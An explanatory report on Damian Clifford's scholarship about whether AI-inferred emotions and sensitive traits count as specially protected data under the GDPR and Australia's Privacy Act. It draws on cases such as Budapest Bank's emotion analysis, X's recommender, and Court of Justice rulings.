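# Damian Clifford on AI, Sensitive Inferences and the Limits of Data Protection Law

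## Clifford's question and the law behind it

Damian Clifford is a legal scholar at the London School of Economics who works on data protection and privacy. Much of his writing concerns what lawyers call sensitive inferences, which machine learning has made common. A company holds ordinary data about a person, uses software to infer something the person never disclosed, such as a mood, an illness or a political leaning, and acts on the result. Data protection law in Europe and in many countries elsewhere gives extra protection to certain listed kinds of data, but it is often unclear whether a sensitive inference qualifies.

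For example, Budapest Bank in Hungary recorded every call to its customer service line. Each night a program searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state. It ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees used the ranking to choose whom to ring back. The bank stored the results with the recordings for 45 days, did not tell callers about the analysis and gave them no way to object. The Hungarian data protection authority began investigating on its own initiative in 2021. In February 2022 it ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions unless it could do so lawfully, and fined it about €650,000, according to *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary on the website of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. The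 law blog Technology's Legal Edge described the fine as the authority's highest to date.

All the breaches in that summary concern rules that apply to any personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person. The bank had no valid legal basis, did not inform callers and ignored their right to object. The summary lists no breach of Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers especially sensitive data. A regulator could therefore decide a case about anger under the general rules alone, although the absence of Article 9 is not a ruling that emotions fall outside it.

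### How a model infers a mood or a trait

Most such software rests on machine learning, which Clifford, Richardson and Witzleb, in *Artificial intelligence and sensitive inferences* (2022), describe as training models on labelled data so that they can predict and classify. A developer who wants to detect anger on the phone might start with recordings of old calls and pay people to mark each one as angry or not. Software turns each recording into a list of numbers, for example for pitch, loudness and speaking rate. Training then finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum comes out high for the calls marked angry and low for the rest. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the formula is

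p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the list of numbers for one call, w the list of weights, b a constant and p the estimated probability that the label applies. Neural networks stack many such sums on top of one another, but their training follows the same principle of comparing output with label and adjusting the weights to shrink the error. The developer can then run the model on a call that nobody has marked. Strictly speaking, the result is an estimate of how a human marker would have labelled the call. The caller need not have mentioned her feelings at all.

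Input that looks innocuous can also reveal sensitive traits. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti (2025) tested what large language models infer about their users. They wrote 2,500 prompts in which an invented user stated their gender, their race and whether they were rich or poor. They fed the prompts to four openly available models and trained logistic regression classifiers to recover the stated traits from the numbers each model computed internally. The classifiers for the three larger models scored above 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then applied the same classifiers to prompts that contained only a name, a job or a preference. The classifier for the French model Magistral scored 0.984 at recovering, from a surname alone, the race most common among people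 with that name in US census records.

These hidden associations also seem to affect the answers users get. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". But when it had to choose between stereotypically male and female occupations, it recommended the male one in 82.7% of cases if the user's stored information mentioned a sport associated with men, and in 62.5% if it mentioned one associated with women. The same procedure recovers race, gender and wealth, but only race is on the GDPR's list of specially protected data.

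Emotion AI applies these methods to feelings. Valcke, Clifford and Dessers call it "emotional AI" in *Constitutional Challenges in the Emotional AI Era* (2021), and use the term for technologies that their makers claim can detect, classify and respond appropriately to people's emotions. That claim is contested, and how well the systems work is a separate legal issue. The signals they list are facial expressions, physiological measurements, voice, body movements and eye tracking. Text can also be used, as in the keyword search at Budapest Bank. They give the example of cameras at the Piccadilly Lights advertising screens in London, which until September 2018 estimated the age, sex and mood of people in the crowd to adjust the advertising. They also cite evidence that Facebook had offered to let advertisers target teenagers according to their mood, estimated in real time. Other uses they mention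 include spotting drowsy drivers and assessing job applicants.

### Inference without anyone asking for it

Budapest Bank set out to identify angry callers, but other systems infer sensitive traits without being designed to. *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) places several systems of the social media platform X on a continuum between these two cases. X's advertising system is at the deliberate end. It let the energy company TotalEnergies exclude users interested in Green politicians or in "kosher" products from its audience. "Who to follow", which suggests accounts to users, is towards the other end.

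The evidence on "Who to follow" comes from a larger study by the same researchers, *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (2026). In France, 682 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded 2,549,008 suggestions X showed them between January 2023 and May 2024. The researchers studied 26,509 accounts, including the volunteers' accounts and every account that X had suggested to at least two of them.

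X's recommender represents each account as an embedding, a point with 256 coordinates. It learns the coordinates from behaviour such as following, reposting and clicking, and selects candidates for recommendation by how similar their points are. X has published the general design but not the coordinates, so the researchers computed the coordinates that would best explain the suggestions they had observed and the record of who follows whom. They took political leanings from an existing dataset, which covered 8,249 of the accounts. It places accounts on a left-right scale from 0 to 10 according to the members of parliament they follow, and calibrates the scale with survey data.

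Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then searched the 256-dimensional space for the direction along which the accounts' positions best matched their left-right scores. The correlation was 0.887, against 0.562 for the best direction for age and 0.384 for gender. The political direction was nearly perpendicular to the other two, so the recommender had not just picked up age or gender differences that correlate with politics. To test whether the political information affected the suggestions, they removed it from the reconstructed space and generated 50 new suggestions for each account. The political diversity of the suggested accounts rose by roughly half a standard deviation, while the topics those accounts posted about stayed much the same.

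It is less certain how closely this describes X's own system. The reconstruction scored 0.700 at telling suggested accounts from others in held-out data, which is clearly better than the simple alternatives but far from a copy. It covers suggestions seen in a browser but not in the phone app. The reconstructed positions and the left-right scores also both draw on who follows whom, which may explain some of the correlation. *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* (Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti, 2026) also reports the general effect, in a partly simulated experiment where the recommender had only minimal platform data.

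X's code also includes deliberate political labelling. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a component built on the AI model Grok attaches 13 annotations to every post when X switches it on, and one of them classifies the post as left, right or neutral. Another setting, off by default, logs how many posts of each kind a user has seen.

### Two tiers of protection

The GDPR, in force since 2018, applies only to personal data. Valcke and her co-authors note that the Piccadilly cameras may have fallen outside it because the operator claimed to anonymise faces immediately. The regulation sorts personal data into two tiers.

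The general tier covers all personal data. The controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, needs one of six legal bases. One is consent, and another, popular with businesses, is a "legitimate interest" that is not outweighed by the interests of the data subject, the person the data are about. The controller must also state its purposes and keep to them, tell people what it is doing, and respect their rights, which in many cases include a right to object.

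The stricter tier covers what the GDPR calls special categories of personal data. These are data about a person's health, sex life, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophical convictions, and membership of a trade union, together with genetic data and any biometric data used to identify someone. Emotions are not on the list. *Rethinking Sensitive Data in the Age of AI* (2025), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, traces the idea of special categories to European privacy laws of the 1970s. The usual justification, according to Quinn and Malgieri (2022), is that processing such data carries a higher risk of discrimination and related harms.

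Article 9 prohibits processing sensitive data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and the controller still needs a legal basis from the general tier. Neither legitimate interest nor the need to perform a contract is among the exceptions. Several of the exceptions concern matters such as health care, employment law and legal claims, which are of little use to an advertiser or a call centre. Such a business will usually have to obtain explicit consent, an express statement that the person agrees to the specific use.

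A controller that processes special category data on a large scale must also assess the impact beforehand and, if this processing is part of its core activity, appoint a data protection officer. A controller may use such data to make fully automated decisions with serious effects only if the person explicitly consents or a law that serves a substantial public interest allows it. The EU's Digital Services Act also bars online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics) that uses special category data.

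Budapest Bank carried out a legitimate interest assessment, which the Hungarian authority found inadequate. If the callers' emotional states had counted as special category data, even a flawless one would not have been enough, and the bank would probably have had to ask each caller for explicit consent before running the software.

All this assumes that a controller can tell which tier its data belong to. Clifford, Richardson and Witzleb point out that this is difficult because AI can generate sensitive inferences from "seemingly anodyne personal data", including metadata such as the time and length of a call. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, describe the most extreme form of this worry, which is that if AI can infer "everything from everything", no rule that depends on categories of data can hold.

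### Clifford and his co-authors

Clifford wrote his doctoral thesis, *The Legal Limits to the Monetisation of Online Emotions* (2019), at KU Leuven, where Peggy Valcke was one of his two supervisors. He moved to the Australian National University as a postdoctoral fellow in 2020, became a senior lecturer there in 2021, and joined the LSE as an assistant professor in September 2025. The 2021 chapter with Valcke and Viltė Kristina Dessers, whom his LSE page lists as Vilte Steponėnaitė, draws heavily on the thesis. The 2022 chapter, with Megan Richardson and Normann Witzleb, deals most directly with sensitive inferences. Its published title ends "New Challenges for Data Protection Laws", while the LSE page gives the subtitle as "Protecting Sensitive Personal Data in the Age of Anxiety". His book *Data Protection Law and Emotion* (2024) uses emotional AI as a case study to examine how far data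 protection law can work when emotions shape people's decisions. In a 2019 interview with the Information Law and Policy Centre in London, Clifford said that legal research on AI should start from specific applications and that ethical analysis should not replace regulation.

### The question for the law

Clifford had spoken at the same centre in February 2018, on emotion detection. Edina Harbinja, a law lecturer on the panel, asked on Twitter that day whether data about emotions, or "emotion insights", are personal data or sensitive personal data. The centre reproduces her question on its page for the event, *Emotion detection personalisation and autonomous decision making online* (2018). The distinction between data and insights matters because a recording of a voice and the conclusion that the speaker is angry might belong in different legal categories. It also matters when the stricter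 rules begin to apply, which might be as soon as a company collects data from which someone could infer a trait, only once a model has computed the trait, or only once the company uses the result. In X's recommender, the trait exists as a direction in a 256-dimensional space, and as far as anyone outside the company knows, nobody at X has ever measured it.

Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, call the legal status of inferences "heavily disputed". The legal analysis has to establish whether an inference about a sensitive trait or an emotion belongs in the stricter tier of protection, and what protection the person has if it does not.

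## Whether the GDPR's special categories cover inferred traits and emotions

Clifford's 2019 thesis works through the GDPR's definitions one at a time. Two products illustrate how those definitions apply: a smartwatch that estimates its wearer's stress from her heart rate, and an advertising profile that records a man as probably feeling low, based on what he reads and plays online, so that advertisers can target him by mood. Clifford returned to smartwatches in a 2023 talk, *Data Protection and (In)accuracy*, whose abstract refers to the "purported capacity" of such devices to turn innocuous data into sensitive inferences.

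### Whether the data are personal

An inference easily counts as "information" in the GDPR's definition of personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about exam answers and an examiner's comments on them, the Court of Justice held that the term includes opinions and assessments, which would cover an estimate that a woman is stressed. The estimate can be wrong and still be personal data, since the GDPR includes a duty to erase or correct personal data that are inaccurate.

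Data can also be personal without the company knowing anyone's name. It is enough that the company can single a person out, as it can with an advertising cookie. The watch and the mood profile therefore both involve personal data.

Nadezhda Purtova has argued that a definition this broad threatens to make data protection "the law of everything", covering even weather readings in a smart city. Clifford disagrees. He imagines a driver, Philip, whose insurer sets his premium partly by local rainfall. The insurer's conclusion about Philip is personal data, but the rainfall figures, which describe a district, are not. Similarly, Clifford argues that what a machine learning model infers about one person relates to that person, even though the model will not necessarily identify any of the thousands of people it was trained on.

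The cameras at Piccadilly Lights are harder to classify because the operator claimed that it anonymised faces immediately. Valcke and colleagues, who object to the cameras mainly on ethical grounds, report that the software inferred mood from whether a person seemed to be frowning or laughing, and also detected glasses and beards.

The GDPR's wording only partly helps the operator. "Processing" includes collecting, using and erasing data, so a camera that captures a recognisable face and discards it a moment later has arguably processed personal data. In the operator's favour, a person counts as identifiable only if the means of identifying them are "reasonably likely to be used", and in *Breyer* (2016) the Court of Justice excluded identification that would take a disproportionate effort. Whatever the system kept afterwards, such as a count of frowning men with beards, was probably anonymous.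 If so, Article 9 could not apply to it, because special category data are a subset of personal data.

### Biometric data

Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. This covers the mathematical template that software extracts from a photograph of a fingerprint, but not the photograph itself. The legal scholar Els Kindt criticised this definition because it lets companies build large collections of facial images before the stricter rules apply. She preferred to ask whether data are fit for automated identification. Clifford thought that test too broad because it could make Google Image Search, or a small website with photographs, unlawful, since nobody could get explicit consent from everyone pictured.

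Article 9 is narrower still, covering biometric data only when it is processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". Kindt reads "identifying" as engineers do, to mean comparing one sample with many stored templates to find out whose it is. On her reading, Article 9 excludes verification, which compares a sample with a single template, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face. Catherine Jasserand includes verification because data protection law uses "identification" more broadly than engineers do. On either reading, this part of Article 9 would not cover a company that measures stress or mood, because its purpose is not to establish or confirm who someone is.

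Clifford proposes a wider reading, under which unique identification may be a by-product of the purpose. He points out that the rest of Article 9 protects data about health, religion or sexual orientation because of what they are, whatever the controller's purpose, and he sees no reason to treat biometric data differently. On this reading, the watch may qualify, because it analyses the wearer's body to tell her about her own emotions and cannot do so without tying the bodily data to her in particular. The advertising network only needs to reach the same browser again. It singles the man out without establishing his unique identity, so his profile stays in the general tier.

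Clifford admits that the point is uncertain and that the narrower reading "may indeed be the correct one". The words "for the purpose of" favour that reading. His analysis of the watch also depends on the bodily data identifying the wearer, whereas a real watch usually identifies her through her account and could do so without her heart rate.

### Health data

Clifford thinks the dispute about biometrics may matter little for smart devices, because the same readings may be health data. Under Article 4(15), data count as health data if they relate to someone's physical or mental health and reveal something about the state of it. The Court of Justice interpreted the concept broadly under the GDPR's predecessor, holding in *Lindqvist* (2003) that a statement on a parish website that a woman had injured her foot was data concerning health. Because the page's author had no medical purpose, Clifford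 concludes that purpose does not decide whether data are sensitive.

In 2015 the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, applied this approach to wellbeing apps in an annex to a letter. It counted three kinds of information as health data:

- data that are inherently medical
- raw sensor data that someone could use, alone or with other data, to draw conclusions about a person's health
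- the conclusions themselves, whether or not they are accurate

It also noted that regulators had treated data about a person's "intellectual and emotional capacity" as health data. The letter does not bind courts. Clifford considers the item on sensor data the most controversial, because sensors can show more about health as technology improves. Drawing on Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé's 2017 work on "quasi-health data", he says the real difficulty is how far the category extends beyond plainly medical information.

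In an example close to the mood profile, the Working Party said that posting sad messages on a social network does not involve health data, but analysing them to find out whether their author is depressed does. Clifford asks about cases in between, such as an advertiser that analyses the same posts only to learn how the author feels at that moment and designs its system never to keep a longer record. He finds no clear answer, but suggests that much depends on the scale of the processing and on whether anyone could infer the person's state of health without a further technical step. By that standard, a daily mood record kept for several weeks is more likely to count as health data than a record of one evening's low mood, which is weak evidence of illness.

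Clifford is more definite about the watch. He says Article 9 applies to devices that monitor emotional wellbeing, and still applies if the maker later wants to use the readings for advertising or pass them to an insurer. The maker would then need a new exception, which in practice means explicit consent. Clifford calls it "questionable" whether detecting emotions from text or from someone's choice of content necessarily involves sensitive data.

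### Data that "reveal" something else

An advertising profile that records a person's mood usually lists their interests too. Article 9 covers data "revealing" traits such as ethnic origin, political opinions and religious beliefs. José González Cabañas and colleagues showed in 2018 that advertisers on Facebook could target people by interests closely linked to such traits, including interest in a particular religion. Facebook maintained that an interest in a religion is not a statement of the user's own faith, so the data are not sensitive in content.

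Clifford rejects this as contrary to the case law and to the GDPR's structure and aims. He suggests borrowing a test the Working Party developed for deciding whether information "relates to" a person, based on content, purpose and result. A list of party members is sensitive because of its content. A profile that a company builds to exploit people's beliefs is sensitive because of its purpose, even if it never names a belief. Clifford regards both as fairly uncontroversial. Result is more difficult, because data might then become sensitive merely because they permit a sensitive inference, whatever the controller intended. He calls extending the test this far "extremely controversial".

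Clifford's thesis discusses this question under the heading "The 'sensitivisation' of everything". One example is a home device that listens continuously to judge emotions from tone of voice. It also records what people say, which will eventually include their illnesses, politics and sex lives. Clifford quotes Lilian Edwards, who concluded that if algorithms keep improving, perhaps "everything is special category data", which might be a reason to reconsider the division between special category and other personal data.

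To contain the problem, Clifford distinguishes data that someone could use to infer a trait from data that someone has actually processed to reveal it. He treats only the inferred data as sensitive. This fits awkwardly with a test based on results, which would cover some inferences nobody meant to draw, and he leaves a fuller analysis outside the thesis. He returned to the categories in *The Challenge to Information Categories* (2024), part of his book *Data Protection Law and Emotion*.

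### Three rulings by the Court of Justice

Since the thesis, the Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled three times on data that reveal sensitive traits indirectly. The earliest case came from Lithuania, where the heads of publicly funded bodies had to declare their private interests and the Chief Ethics Commission published most of each declaration online. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* recounts that the applicant was sanctioned for failing to file a declaration. The declarations named the person's spouse or partner, and the Court observed in *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) that such a name can reveal sexual orientation.

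An argument for a narrow reading rested on the wording of Article 9, which refers to data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. "Concerning" might imply a closer link. The law firm Wiggin reports that the Court rejected this argument because it would treat some types of sensitive data differently from others. Publishing data likely to disclose sexual orientation indirectly therefore counted as processing special category data. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, points out that the Court left it to the court in Vilnius to decide whether the data in this case qualified. The inference was also very short, and any reader of the website could make it without software. The ruling does not settle how long a chain of reasoning can be before data no longer count as revealing its conclusion.

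In Case C-252/21 (2023), the Court addressed intent more directly. Germany's competition authority had forbidden Meta to combine Facebook accounts with data about users' visits to other websites and apps unless the users consented. Some of those sites, such as dating sites for gay people, relate to Article 9 traits. The Court held that collecting data about such visits and linking it to an account is special category processing if this allows a protected trait to be revealed, whether or not the information is correct or Meta was trying to obtain it. The Court added that when sensitive and non-sensitive data are collected together and cannot be separated, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. It left the national court to decide whether the data Meta collected revealed such traits.

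The third case concerned how probable an inference about a customer's health must be for the data to count as health data. A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, including non-prescription ones, and a competitor sued him for handling customers' health data without their explicit consent. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court, proposed looking at all the circumstances and requiring "a certain degree of certainty". The law firm HÄRTING reports in *The Handling of Sensitive Data in Online Shops* that he pointed out that people often buy such medicines to keep in stock or for someone else.

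The Court of Justice of the European Union did not follow him. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), a customer's name, delivery address and order details together count as health data because they can reveal someone's health "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". This holds even if the medicine is only probably for the customer, though the Court did not set a minimum probability. The Court relied on *Lindqvist* and on the Lithuanian and Meta cases, as Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription Medicines and the GDPR* notes.

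Together the rulings undermine most of Facebook's old argument. They also go further than Clifford's distinction between possible and actual inferences. The Court treated the orders of the pharmacist's customers as health data even though he had not tried to infer anything about their health.

They help less with emotions. A medicine has a stated therapeutic use, so an order for it points fairly directly to a health complaint, but a low mood has no fixed link to an illness. The case for putting the smartwatch's data under Article 9 is stronger than it was in 2019, especially if its maker advertises the watch for mental wellbeing. The mood profile's status is still uncertain unless the company keeps the profile long enough, or combines it with enough other data, to indicate something about health.

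All three cases also involved facts that a person can interpret unaided. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiment showed that an account's coordinates in X's recommender encode its owner's politics, but only someone who trains another model can extract that information. The phrase "allows to be revealed" might cover this. The Court has not yet had to decide whether a deduction that only a machine can make counts as a deduction in the Court's sense.

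### Whether everything becomes sensitive

If the phrase does cover it, the category may become too large to be useful. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) calls the whole approach "a dead end". He argues that the categories are arbitrary and have blurry boundaries, and that machine learning can draw sensitive inferences from most nonsensitive data. If the law also protects the data behind such inferences, nearly all personal data are arguably sensitive. He would regulate according to harm and risk instead. The title of Fox Rothschild's *Is Everything Sensitive Data* (2022) suggests that practising lawyers reacted similarly to the Lithuanian ruling.

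Under the GDPR, an online shop could then no longer rely on its contract with the customer to process an ordinary order, because Article 9 has no exception for contracts. It would have to ask for explicit consent, and so would almost everyone else. People would soon click through these requests without reading them, including the few that concerned something serious.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum dispute the factual premise that AI can infer everything from everything. They attribute this impression to what they call conceptual overfitting, in which developers simplify a complicated concept to fit data that are easy to collect, even if the data represent it poorly or have nothing to do with it. The model may then score well on its own test set, but only by reproducing the simplified version. The Piccadilly cameras are a fair example, since "mood" there meant a frown or a laugh. Engelmann and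 Nissenbaum add that legislators did not give up categories of data in response to earlier alarms about computerised records in the 1970s and 1980s and state surveillance in the 2000s.

The study of X gives them some support. The accounts' coordinates matched political leaning far more closely than gender, so the same data can reveal one trait well and another badly.

Their argument does not fully answer Solove, because the law protects wrong inferences too. If a company labels a man depressed on the basis of worthless evidence, the label is still health data. Companies can produce any number of such labels, so bad science does not limit the category there. The quality of the science becomes relevant when nobody has drawn an inference and a court has to decide whether the underlying data reveal a trait. A court that examined the evidence for each claimed link could accept that an order for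 medicine reveals something about health but refuse to say the same of a taste in music. That would limit the category, but every difficult case would involve an argument about statistics.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum also concede part of Solove's point. They do not think that types of data are enough on their own, and they recommend contextual integrity, a theory that considers the type of data together with who shares it, with whom and for what purpose. Clifford's test of content, purpose and result partly resembles this, although he derives it from the GDPR's concept of personal data.

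### Proposals to redraw the list

A leaked draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would have greatly narrowed Article 9 by limiting most of its categories to data that directly reveal a trait of a specific person. Orders for medicine and visits to dating sites might then have counted as ordinary personal data. The Commission left this change out of the proposal it published on 19 November 2025, which went to the European Parliament and the Council for negotiation.

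The published text did propose two new exceptions. One would allow leftover special category data in the development and operation of AI systems, provided that the developer tries to avoid and remove them. The other would allow biometric verification when the data or the means of using them stay under the person's sole control. The second exception makes sense only if Article 9 already covers verification, which Jasserand argued and Kindt denied.

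A recent book, *A Datafied Mind*, proposes adding "mind data" to the GDPR's special categories as a separate category. According to *When Minds Are Turned into Data* (Cambridge University Press, 2026), this would protect information about a person's inner state, whatever technology or bodily measurement produced it. The advertiser's record of a low mood would then seem to be sensitive without anyone having to show that it reveals an illness or identifies a person by their body.

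## Why sensitive categories differ, and what Australian law covers

Lists of sensitive data differ because legislators have reached different answers about what makes some data riskier than the rest. Egypt's 2020 data protection statute treats financial data and all data about children as sensitive, but the GDPR doesn't list either category. Australia's Privacy Act 1988 includes membership of a professional association, which the GDPR omits, and criminal records, which the GDPR regulates in a separate article. Neither the Australian nor the European list mentions emotions.

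The 2022 chapter by Clifford, Richardson and Witzleb examines why some data receive stronger protection and why the categories vary despite efforts to harmonise the law, according to the abstract published by the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. In their view, machine learning raises "important new questions for policymakers" because it blurs the line between ordinary and sensitive data.

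The same three scholars had discussed what makes data sensitive a year earlier, in an article on online advertising, *Adtech and Children's Data Rights* (Archbold, Clifford and colleagues, 2021). They write that data can be sensitive because of its subject matter, such as health or ethnic origin, or because the person it describes is vulnerable. A child's health record is sensitive for both reasons. They also describe how disclosure can endanger people in societies that prohibit their sexuality or political opinions, and how a company can use what it knows about someone to manipulate them.

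The danger of disclosure depends on local laws and prejudices, which may explain some of the variation between lists of sensitive categories. Manipulation doesn't require disclosure, because an advertiser can exploit an inference without showing it to anyone, including the person concerned.

Some laws do not mention inferences. *Smart inference-driven risks* (2025), an article comparing Egyptian and EU law, finds that the Egyptian statute does not protect inferences about sensitive data. The article recommends that Egyptian regulators and courts assess such inferences by the risk they create, much as Solove proposes for privacy law in general.

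### The Australian definition

Section 6 of the Privacy Act defines sensitive information as personal information that is "information or an opinion" about someone's:

- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions or membership of a political association
- religious beliefs or affiliations, or philosophical beliefs
- membership of a trade union or of a professional or trade association
- sexual orientation or practices
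- criminal record

The definition also covers health information, genetic information, biometric templates, and biometric information that an organisation will use for automated verification or identification.

The word "opinion" matters most for inferences. If a model estimates that a customer is probably Catholic, the estimate is an opinion about her religious beliefs. The Act's definition of personal information includes opinions "whether true or not", so a company cannot avoid the rules by arguing that its model is often wrong. The Australian text is more direct about inferences than Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers data "revealing" a trait and left the Court of Justice to decide how far that extends.

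The definition is less helpful about the data from which someone draws the opinion. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, says in its guidelines on the Act that information may be sensitive if it clearly implies a listed trait. It gives a surname as an example of information that does not, even if the surname has a particular ethnic origin. Yet Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiment suggests that a surname can be strong statistical evidence of ethnic origin. Under the OAIC's approach, the surname is still ordinary information until someone infers ethnic origin from it.

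The Act treats biometric information as sensitive only if it is to be used for automated verification or identification. A shop that uses a camera to measure how much customers smile, but not to recognise them, is therefore not collecting sensitive information under this rule. The result is similar under the narrow reading of Article 9. Biometric templates may be an exception, because the Act does not define them or limit them to a particular purpose. If the camera system builds a mathematical model of each face before estimating a mood, the shop may still be collecting sensitive information.

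In Australia, an estimate that a caller is angry, like the estimates made at Budapest Bank, would be personal information but probably not sensitive information. An estimate that the caller is depressed would be sensitive because it is an opinion about their health.

### Whether inferring counts as collecting

Australian Privacy Principle 3, one of 13 in the Act, sets the rules for collecting personal information. A company may collect ordinary personal information without consent if it reasonably needs the information for its functions or activities. To collect sensitive information, it also needs the person's consent, unless an exception applies, such as when another law requires the collection.

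A company that computes a trait from its own records obtains nothing from outside, so it could argue that it has only used information it already held. Principle 6 governs use, and often allows a company to use ordinary information for a related purpose without consent if the person would reasonably expect it.

The OAIC rejects that argument. Its 2018 guide to data analytics describes "collection via creation", which happens when an organisation generates new personal information from what it already has. Under the OAIC's October 2024 guidance on commercially available AI products, an organisation that uses an AI system to generate or infer personal information is likewise collecting it, and must comply with Principle 3. For a sensitive inference, this means getting consent before running the model.

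The OAIC's position makes practical sense, because without it a company could avoid the consent rule by working out a person's religion instead of asking about it. But the guidance does not bind courts, and a company could use the wording of the Act to argue against it. Principle 3 applies to information that an organisation "solicits", which the Act defines as requesting another entity to provide it. A company that runs software on its own records has made no such request. Principle 4 covers unsolicited information and would require the company to destroy anything it could not have collected under Principle 3. However, it applies to information that an organisation "receives", and that word also fits poorly with information the organisation computed itself.

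Even where the consent rule applies, it may be easy to satisfy. The Act defines consent only as "express consent or implied consent", and Archbold and colleagues note that critics consider this too low a threshold. They cite a 2019 inquiry by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which found that take-it-or-leave-it terms and requests that bundle several consents lower the quality of consumers' consent.

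### A supermarket that predicts pregnancy

Suppose a supermarket chain trains a model on its loyalty card holders' purchases. One customer begins buying unscented lotion and zinc tablets, and the model calculates a 0.87 probability that she is pregnant. The supermarket sends her coupons for nappies.

The Privacy Act exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less, but a supermarket chain will be well above that. The score is personal information because it is attached to her card. The Act defines health information as information or an opinion about a person's health, "including" illness, disability or injury. Pregnancy is not an illness, but that list is not exhaustive, so the score almost certainly qualifies, even if she is not pregnant.

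In the OAIC's view, the supermarket collected this health information when the model produced the score, so it needed her consent by then. The supermarket might argue that she consented through a sentence in the loyalty scheme's terms about analysing purchases to "personalise your experience". But the OAIC's guidelines say that consent should be informed and specific, and a customer who reads that sentence would probably not expect the supermarket to infer whether she is pregnant.

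Even if a court decided that computing the score was not collection, the supermarket would still need the customer's consent to use the score for coupons, because Principle 7 allows a company to use sensitive information for direct marketing only with the person's consent. The dispute about collection would matter more if the supermarket had computed the score but not yet used it, because the rules on security and retention might then be the customer's only protection.

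Her purchases remain ordinary information unless an item, such as a pregnancy test, clearly implies something about her health. The score would also be health data under the GDPR, but the supermarket would need explicit consent. After the Court of Justice's pharmacy ruling, some of the purchases might count as health data before any model ran.

### Proposals to cover inferences expressly

In its 2019 inquiry, the ACCC recommended considering whether the Privacy Act should protect inferred information, particularly about health, religious beliefs or political affiliations. The Attorney-General's Department began a review of the Act in October 2020, and its *Privacy Act Review Discussion Paper* lists the ACCC inquiry among the review's sources. The Financial Rights Legal Centre (2022), a consumer organisation, supported clarifying that personal information includes inferred information. It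 argued that companies use data to build detailed profiles that expose consumers to manipulation, exclusion and discrimination.

The department published its Review Report on 16 February 2023, according to Research Australia's *Response to the Report on the Review of the Privacy Act* (2023). Several of the report's proposals would affect the supermarket. It proposed amending the definition of collection to expressly cover inferred or generated information, and clarifying that sensitive information can be inferred from information that is not sensitive. The first change would put the OAIC's position into the Act, but Parliament would also have to address the word "solicits" to remove the doubt completely.

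The report also proposed that any collection, use or disclosure of personal information must be "fair and reasonable in the circumstances", judged objectively and regardless of consent. Under this test, the supermarket could no longer rely on its loyalty terms alone. To address the objection that businesses cannot plan around such a vague phrase, the report listed factors to consider, including what a person would reasonably expect, how sensitive the information is, and whether the effect on privacy is proportionate to the benefit. A company could use these factors to assess a project in advance, but two careful companies could still reach opposite conclusions about the pregnancy score.

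*Submission on the Attorney-General's Department Privacy Act Review Report 2022* discusses another proposal, which would ban advertising targeted using sensitive information, with an exception for "socially beneficial content". The ban would presumably cover the nappy coupons. A public health campaign warning pregnant women about smoking might fall under the exception, even though it would depend on the same inference.

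In September 2023 the government agreed "in principle" to the changes on inferred information and to the fair and reasonable test. That committed it to more consultation and an assessment of the costs, but not to legislation. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 left out both proposals. It created a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy and will require organisations, from 10 December 2026, to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. It also required the OAIC to write a privacy code for children. Enforcement has since become more active. OAIC (2026) announced on 3 December that it had used new powers to issue infringement and compliance notices for the first time.

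On 31 August 2026, the government released the draft Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill, its second round of changes, for consultation. According to the Attorney-General's announcement, *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), the bill includes the fair and reasonable test, stricter standards for consent, and a right to have large digital platforms erase personal information. Businesses would also need clear permission to trade in personal information such as shopping habits. Adam Ford writes in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms* that the package is much broader than the public debate about smart glasses and erasure suggests.

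The announcement does not mention inferences. The limits on trading would stop the supermarket from secretly buying records of what its customers purchase elsewhere, but a model trained on its own sales would not need those records. The fair and reasonable test would help the customer more, since the Attorney-General says it is meant to stop companies using information for purposes "Australians would never expect". Consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and the department's consultation page, *Privacy Reform* (2026), describes the Bill as subject to further government consideration.

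### Children and targeted advertising

Archbold and colleagues proposed a rule for children that does not depend on whether a trait is on a list. They describe the automated auctions that fill advertising space while a web page loads. Software reads a visitor's browsing history from cookies and estimates details such as age range and gender, often by comparing the visitor with people who browse similarly. Advertisers then bid to show that visitor an ad. Archbold and colleagues ask how anyone can know that targeting a child by inferred sexuality, mental health or political opinion will not harm the development of the child's identity.

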